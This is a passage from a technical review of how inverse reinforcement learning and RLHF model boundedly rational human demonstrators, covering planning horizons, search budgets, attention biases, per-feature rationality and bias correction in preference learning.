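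Switching to the new planner changed the inferred reward little more than repeating the training did. SC-AIRL's rewards correlated with those of standard AIRL at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, while two runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. A correlation between two learned rewards can't show which one is closer to what the participants wanted.

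Kim and colleagues looked for signs that the inferred depth reflects something real about each person. On the highway, drivers with higher motor impulsivity scores showed a larger increase in depth near the car ahead. More impulsive pedestrians tended to show a larger decrease near vehicles, but that correlation was not statistically significant. The highway measure also varied widely between training runs, with reliabilities of only 0.17 to 0.28. As a stronger test, they suggest putting the same person under time pressure and checking whether the inferred depth falls.

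### A ten-step horizon in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) found that a horizon H of ten steps worked best, but the horizon has a different meaning there. The method first calculates the best route to the destination from every road segment, then works backwards for H steps using the trajectory version of softmax. For H steps, the simulated traveller chooses randomly, with probabilities set by the resulting values, and then follows the best route exactly.

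Setting the horizon H to 1 gives the action-by-action version of softmax, and an unlimited H gives the trajectory version. Ziebart and colleagues give an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. For this example, the model with horizon H predicts that two thirds of travellers take the shared stretch if the two routes split within the horizon, and half if they split beyond it.

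Barnes and colleagues suggest that a horizon of ten worked best because people may consider every path for some distance and approximate what lies beyond. Their results don't test this directly. The model finds the exact best route beyond ten steps, so it still assumes that people plan over the full horizon and only confines their randomness to the first ten steps. It therefore describes someone who misses a shortcut twenty junctions away no better than ordinary softmax does.

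The gain in accuracy was also tiny. In nine metropolitan areas, the best model reproduced 50.3 percent of car trips exactly, compared with 50.1 percent for the trajectory rule with the same kind of reward. Barnes and colleagues counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The improvements of 16 and 24 percent in route accuracy are relative to fastest-route planning with hand-tuned penalties. Far more of that improvement comes from a more flexible reward function than from the horizon. With a simple linear reward, the ten-step method reproduced only 45.5 percent of car trips. The practical reason to use the shorter horizon is that it trained 70 percent faster than the trajectory rule.

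The flexible reward includes a separate value for every road segment, and these values can compensate for errors of all kinds. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Travellers used the road anyway, so the learner gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This correction produces better routes, but travellers do not value passing the gate itself. Similarly, if most drivers overlooked a shortcut, the learner could lower the shortcut's reward and keep recommending the longer route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards they learn will not reflect what travellers want.

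### Inferring how long someone searched

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who walks to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to reach. In a second maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but much harder to work out, and the person goes to the blue star. Full-horizon softmax predicts the same choices in both mazes because the true values of the two stars haven't changed.

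Their model gives each person a search budget, b, and infers it together with the reward R:

P(a|s) = Σ P(b) P(a | s, R, b)

The sum runs over possible budgets, and P(b) can differ between people or groups. A single search can provide the predictions for all of these budgets, because a search to depth 20, for example, passes through every shallower depth. The method works for any planning procedure that can stop early and still return an answer.

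In one test, each simulated agent looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The budget model predicted 44 percent of the agents' next actions, compared with 20 percent for softmax, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. Conditions were ideal because the agents followed the model's own planning rule. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, although the agents' random choices must have caused some of them. If they are even partly right, a learner can know exactly how far ahead someone looks and still be wrong about what that person wants.

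The advantage was much smaller with people. In 948 games in which one player described a colour for another to pick out, the budget model and softmax were about equally accurate. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17 percent of moves, compared with 43.77 percent for a model that varied a different search setting and 42.06 percent for imitation without search. The inferred budgets rose with players' strength and with the time they had, which suggests that the budgets track the amount of search. But the chess experiment could not test reward inference, because everyone was trying to win and the researchers had already learned the values of positions from about 6 million human moves.

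### Inferring what someone overlooked

A person can search far enough and still plan with a construal that leaves out something important. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues try to infer such oversights from behaviour. They start from value-guided construal and add a weight λ for each type of object. A person then adopts construal C with probability

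P(C) ∝ exp(U(π_C) − |C| + Σ λ_i n_i(C))

where U(π_C) − |C| is the construal's value, as in the original theory, and n_i(C) is the number of objects of type i that it includes. A negative λ makes the person likely to overlook that type. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may have a negative λ for ice.

In the researchers' simple driving game, ice makes the car slip sideways 40 percent of the time. Suppose a patch of ice lies between traffic cones, and the driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone. Noticing the ice then saves 4 points on average and takes 1 point of effort. With no bias, the odds of including the ice are e³, so the driver notices it about 95 percent of the time. With λ = −10, the odds fall to e⁻⁷, so the driver almost always fails to notice the ice and drives over it.

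Now suppose the ice lies between parked cars. Hitting one loses 100 points and ends the trip, so the driver also misses the 100 points for arriving. Noticing the ice saves about 80 points, so a driver with λ = −10 still notices it. Only a much stronger bias, such as λ = −100, would make them overlook it. The model therefore predicts that a person who overlooks ice when it is only a nuisance will notice it when it is dangerous.

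To infer the weights, the learner considers every construal the driver might have had, calculates how probable the recorded route would be under each, and finds the λ values that make the record most likely. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trips each. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars, because overlooking a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers with quite different weights all notice it, and their routes look the same.

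They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver by adjusting the reward. They simulated 100 trips by a driver with λ = −10 for ice, then gave an IRL algorithm the true reward function and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. It could also fit a discount factor, a rate of purely random actions and β. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver crossed two patches between cones about equally often, whereas the IRL policy crossed the first patch and mostly avoided the second. The IRL policy was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because the IRL planner still accounts for slipping on the ice, so a bonus for driving there doesn't make it act like someone who hasn't noticed the ice.

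The researchers looked for a scenario where IRL would fail, and they restricted the reward to simple bonuses. A learner that could assign any reward to each action in each state could have reproduced the routes, as Skalse and Abate's theory implies, but that reward would have been misleading anywhere else. The result shows that fitting noise, impatience and a plausible extra reward can't always replace a model of attention.

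In a more realistic test, the researchers used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, from Waymo's self-driving car data. To avoid planning from scratch for each construal, they hid some of the vehicles from an existing driving program. The method recovered the biases of 215 drivers, all simulated, from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. It assumes that a driver's construal stays fixed during a trip. It also assumes that the reward is known, so it infers only what the driver overlooked, whereas a reward learner would also have to infer what the driver wants.

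### Uneven attention to what matters

A person may notice everything and still fail to show everything they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu describe someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or too busy with the cup.

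Their model gives each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here τ is a trajectory, φ_i measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it. The behaviour depends on β_i and θ_i only through their product. Suppose the person gives the cup and the laptop equal weights of 2, but β is 1 for the cup and 0.1 for the laptop. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers weights of 2 and 0.2. Someone who paid full attention to both and gave the laptop a weight of 0.2 would behave identically.

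More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, so the robot looks for neglected features, which vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It judges this by comparison with simulated demonstrations. It then tells the person which feature they neglected, asks for new demonstrations, and gives that feature a higher β in these than in the old ones. If the person cares about the laptop, they should now keep the arm at a steady distance from it. Otherwise, they have no reason to change what they do.

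Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised the quality of the inferred reward by 0.021 on a scale normalised to the range of possible scores. Quality fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The gain came from better demonstrations and the new weights together.

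The study had two advantages that a robot at home would lack. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the robot's ability to find what was missing. The researchers also told participants which four things to care about. This gave the researchers a known standard for judging the inferred reward, but it meant that no participant could be indifferent to the laptop.

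### Deviations in the choice rule

Other models leave planning unchanged and make the choice rule more flexible. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that errors can be more frequent in difficult states, such as at a busy junction. But like a constant β, β(s) can't make a worse action the most likely one.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, focus on differences in expertise between people, which matter when a learner combines recordings from several demonstrators. Suppose one of two actions is better by one point, and the learner has to infer which. If an expert with β = 2 chooses an action, the odds that it is the better one are multiplied by e², or 7.4. If a novice with β = 0.2 chooses it, they are multiplied by only 1.2, so it would take ten such choices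 by the novice to match one by the expert. A learner that gave both the same β would put too much weight on the novice's choices and too little on the expert's. According to Kim and colleagues, Beliaev and Pedarsani's method keeps full-horizon planning and explains deviations through the choice rule.

The Boltzmann policy distribution of Laidlaw and Dragan also starts from the true values, but it can represent habits because it applies the exponential to whole ways of playing. Suppose a player can go around a counter on the left, which earns 10 points over the game, or on the right, which earns 8. If these are the only two ways of playing and β = 1, the model initially gives going right a probability of 12 percent. Once the player goes right, the model predicts that they will do so again.

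Laidlaw and Dragan also found that a program using the model collaborated with people as well as programs using imitation-based models, which needed far more human data. But the model requires a known reward. A player's repeated right turns reveal a habit only if left is already known to be better. Otherwise, the player may simply prefer going right.

The most ambitious option is to learn the deviations themselves. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored whether a learner could infer both people's biases and their rewards from data. Lindner and El-Assady describe the results as mixed. The task is difficult because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a learner can't separate a planner from a reward using behaviour alone. It can get around this by first watching people pursue rewards that it knows, but then it has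 to assume that they plan the same way when it doesn't know the reward.

### Predicting people without learning what they want

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur (2025), a language model, on records of psychology experiments to predict what participants would choose. Centaur can learn patterns such as short-sightedness, habits and oversights without anyone specifying them. But it doesn't separate what people want from how they plan, so it provides no reward function for a machine to optimise.

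For some purposes, predicting behaviour is enough. A self-driving car can avoid a pedestrian if it predicts where the pedestrian will step. A machine that chooses on someone's behalf also needs information about what the person wants. At the fork, a perfect model of the person's behaviour would predict a left turn every time. A machine that copied this choice would lose the person 7 points at every visit, and it would have no basis for choosing if someone moved the later reward to the start of the road.

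The same problem affects comparisons between demonstrator models, because researchers can check predictions against recorded behaviour but usually have no record of what people wanted. The table compares the main models on what they add, what they need and how their designers tested them.

| Model | What it adds to softmax | What it needs to know | Test data | Test of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
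| Kim and colleagues | Depth that varies with the situation | A set of possible depths | 99 people in two games | Comparison with standard AIRL's reward |
| Barnes and colleagues | Random choice for ten steps, then the best route | The road map and each destination | Millions of real trips | Whether its best route matches the real one |
| Jacob and colleagues | A hidden search budget | The search procedure | Simulated agents, then people in colour games and chess | None for people's preferences |
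| Banerjee and colleagues | Biased attention to objects | The reward and the types of bias | Simulated drivers | None, since the reward is given |
| Merker and colleagues | A separate β for each feature | The relevant features | Simulations and 12 people | Comparison with assigned objectives |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | Consistent ways of playing | The reward | People playing Overcooked | None, since the reward is given |

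Comparing predicted routes with the ones people actually take is the closest thing to a large-scale test of a reward. But a reward that reproduces people's routes also reproduces their mistakes, so a perfect match would not show that the reward is right.

### Correcting for bias in comparisons

People's comparisons, like their demonstrations, are evidence about what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs or two pieces of behaviour, and a learner infers a reward from their answers. The usual model of these answers is softmax with two options.

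People who choose between finished options don't have to produce a good plan, but they can still judge badly. For example, many people think a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each answer. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

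β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02. Because D depends on the answer and not just on the question, a person who avoids the trap keeps their full weight.

Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct one. A learner with a constant β of 1 infers that the biased answer is better by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. Any other constant changes the size of this gap but not its direction. In the best fit with the β values above, the correct answer is better by about 3.6 points.

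Horter and colleagues simulated this situation with test questions about 29 cognitive biases, making biased answers three times as common as correct ones. The original language model answered correctly 42.4 percent of the time. Training it with the variable β raised this to 67.6 percent, while models trained with a constant β were correct about 1.7 percent of the time.

The result depended heavily on how well the judge detected bias. Performance rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by one point at most for the four types where it did little better than guessing. No real annotators took part, and every question had an answer that the researchers could mark correct. When people state a preference, there may be no such answer, and a judge that discounts their choices may be overruling them. Horter and colleagues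 recognise this risk of paternalism. Each question also involved only a single choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge could recognise that someone had evaluated a long sequence of actions without looking far enough ahead.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried instead to make people's answers fit the model. People compared short clips from a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

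Suppose both clips start ten moves from the goal and last three moves. In clip A the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up a coin, and in clip B it drives towards the goal. The most common RLHF model assumes that people compare partial return, the points earned within each clip. Clip A earns −2 and clip B earns −3, so with β = 1 the model predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer A. A rival model assumes that people compare regret, the amount by which each clip falls short of the best possible play. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 10 = 40 points. This total is still possible after clip B, but after clip A the best possible total is −2 + 50 − 13 = 35. The regret model therefore predicts that fewer than 1 percent will prefer A.

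These models assume very different planning depths. Partial return ignores everything after the clip ends, while regret assumes the person knows the best plan from every position. Regret fitted people's answers better when they had no special training, but the game was simple and the researchers had taught everyone its rules and rewards.

Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding model. This wouldn't work in practice, because it requires knowing the reward that the learner is trying to find. Changing the question is much easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers towards regret, but the effect was smaller and not statistically significant with nine people in each group.

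Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities had a stronger effect, but a better fit didn't always lead to better rewards. After training in partial return, people's answers in the same game fitted that model much better, yet the learner inferred worse rewards from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the partial-return model. For example, when clips are equally long, adding 2 points to every move changes no comparison. But it would turn each move's loss of 1 point into a gain of 1, so a machine could score more by driving around forever than by reaching the goal.

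The reverse happened when people learned about regret in one game and then judged clips from another. The regret model fitted their answers no better than it fitted untrained people's, possibly because the training had tired them, but the learner still inferred better rewards from their answers. Each group had only ten people, and the researchers compared the rewards by looking at learning curves, without a statistical test.
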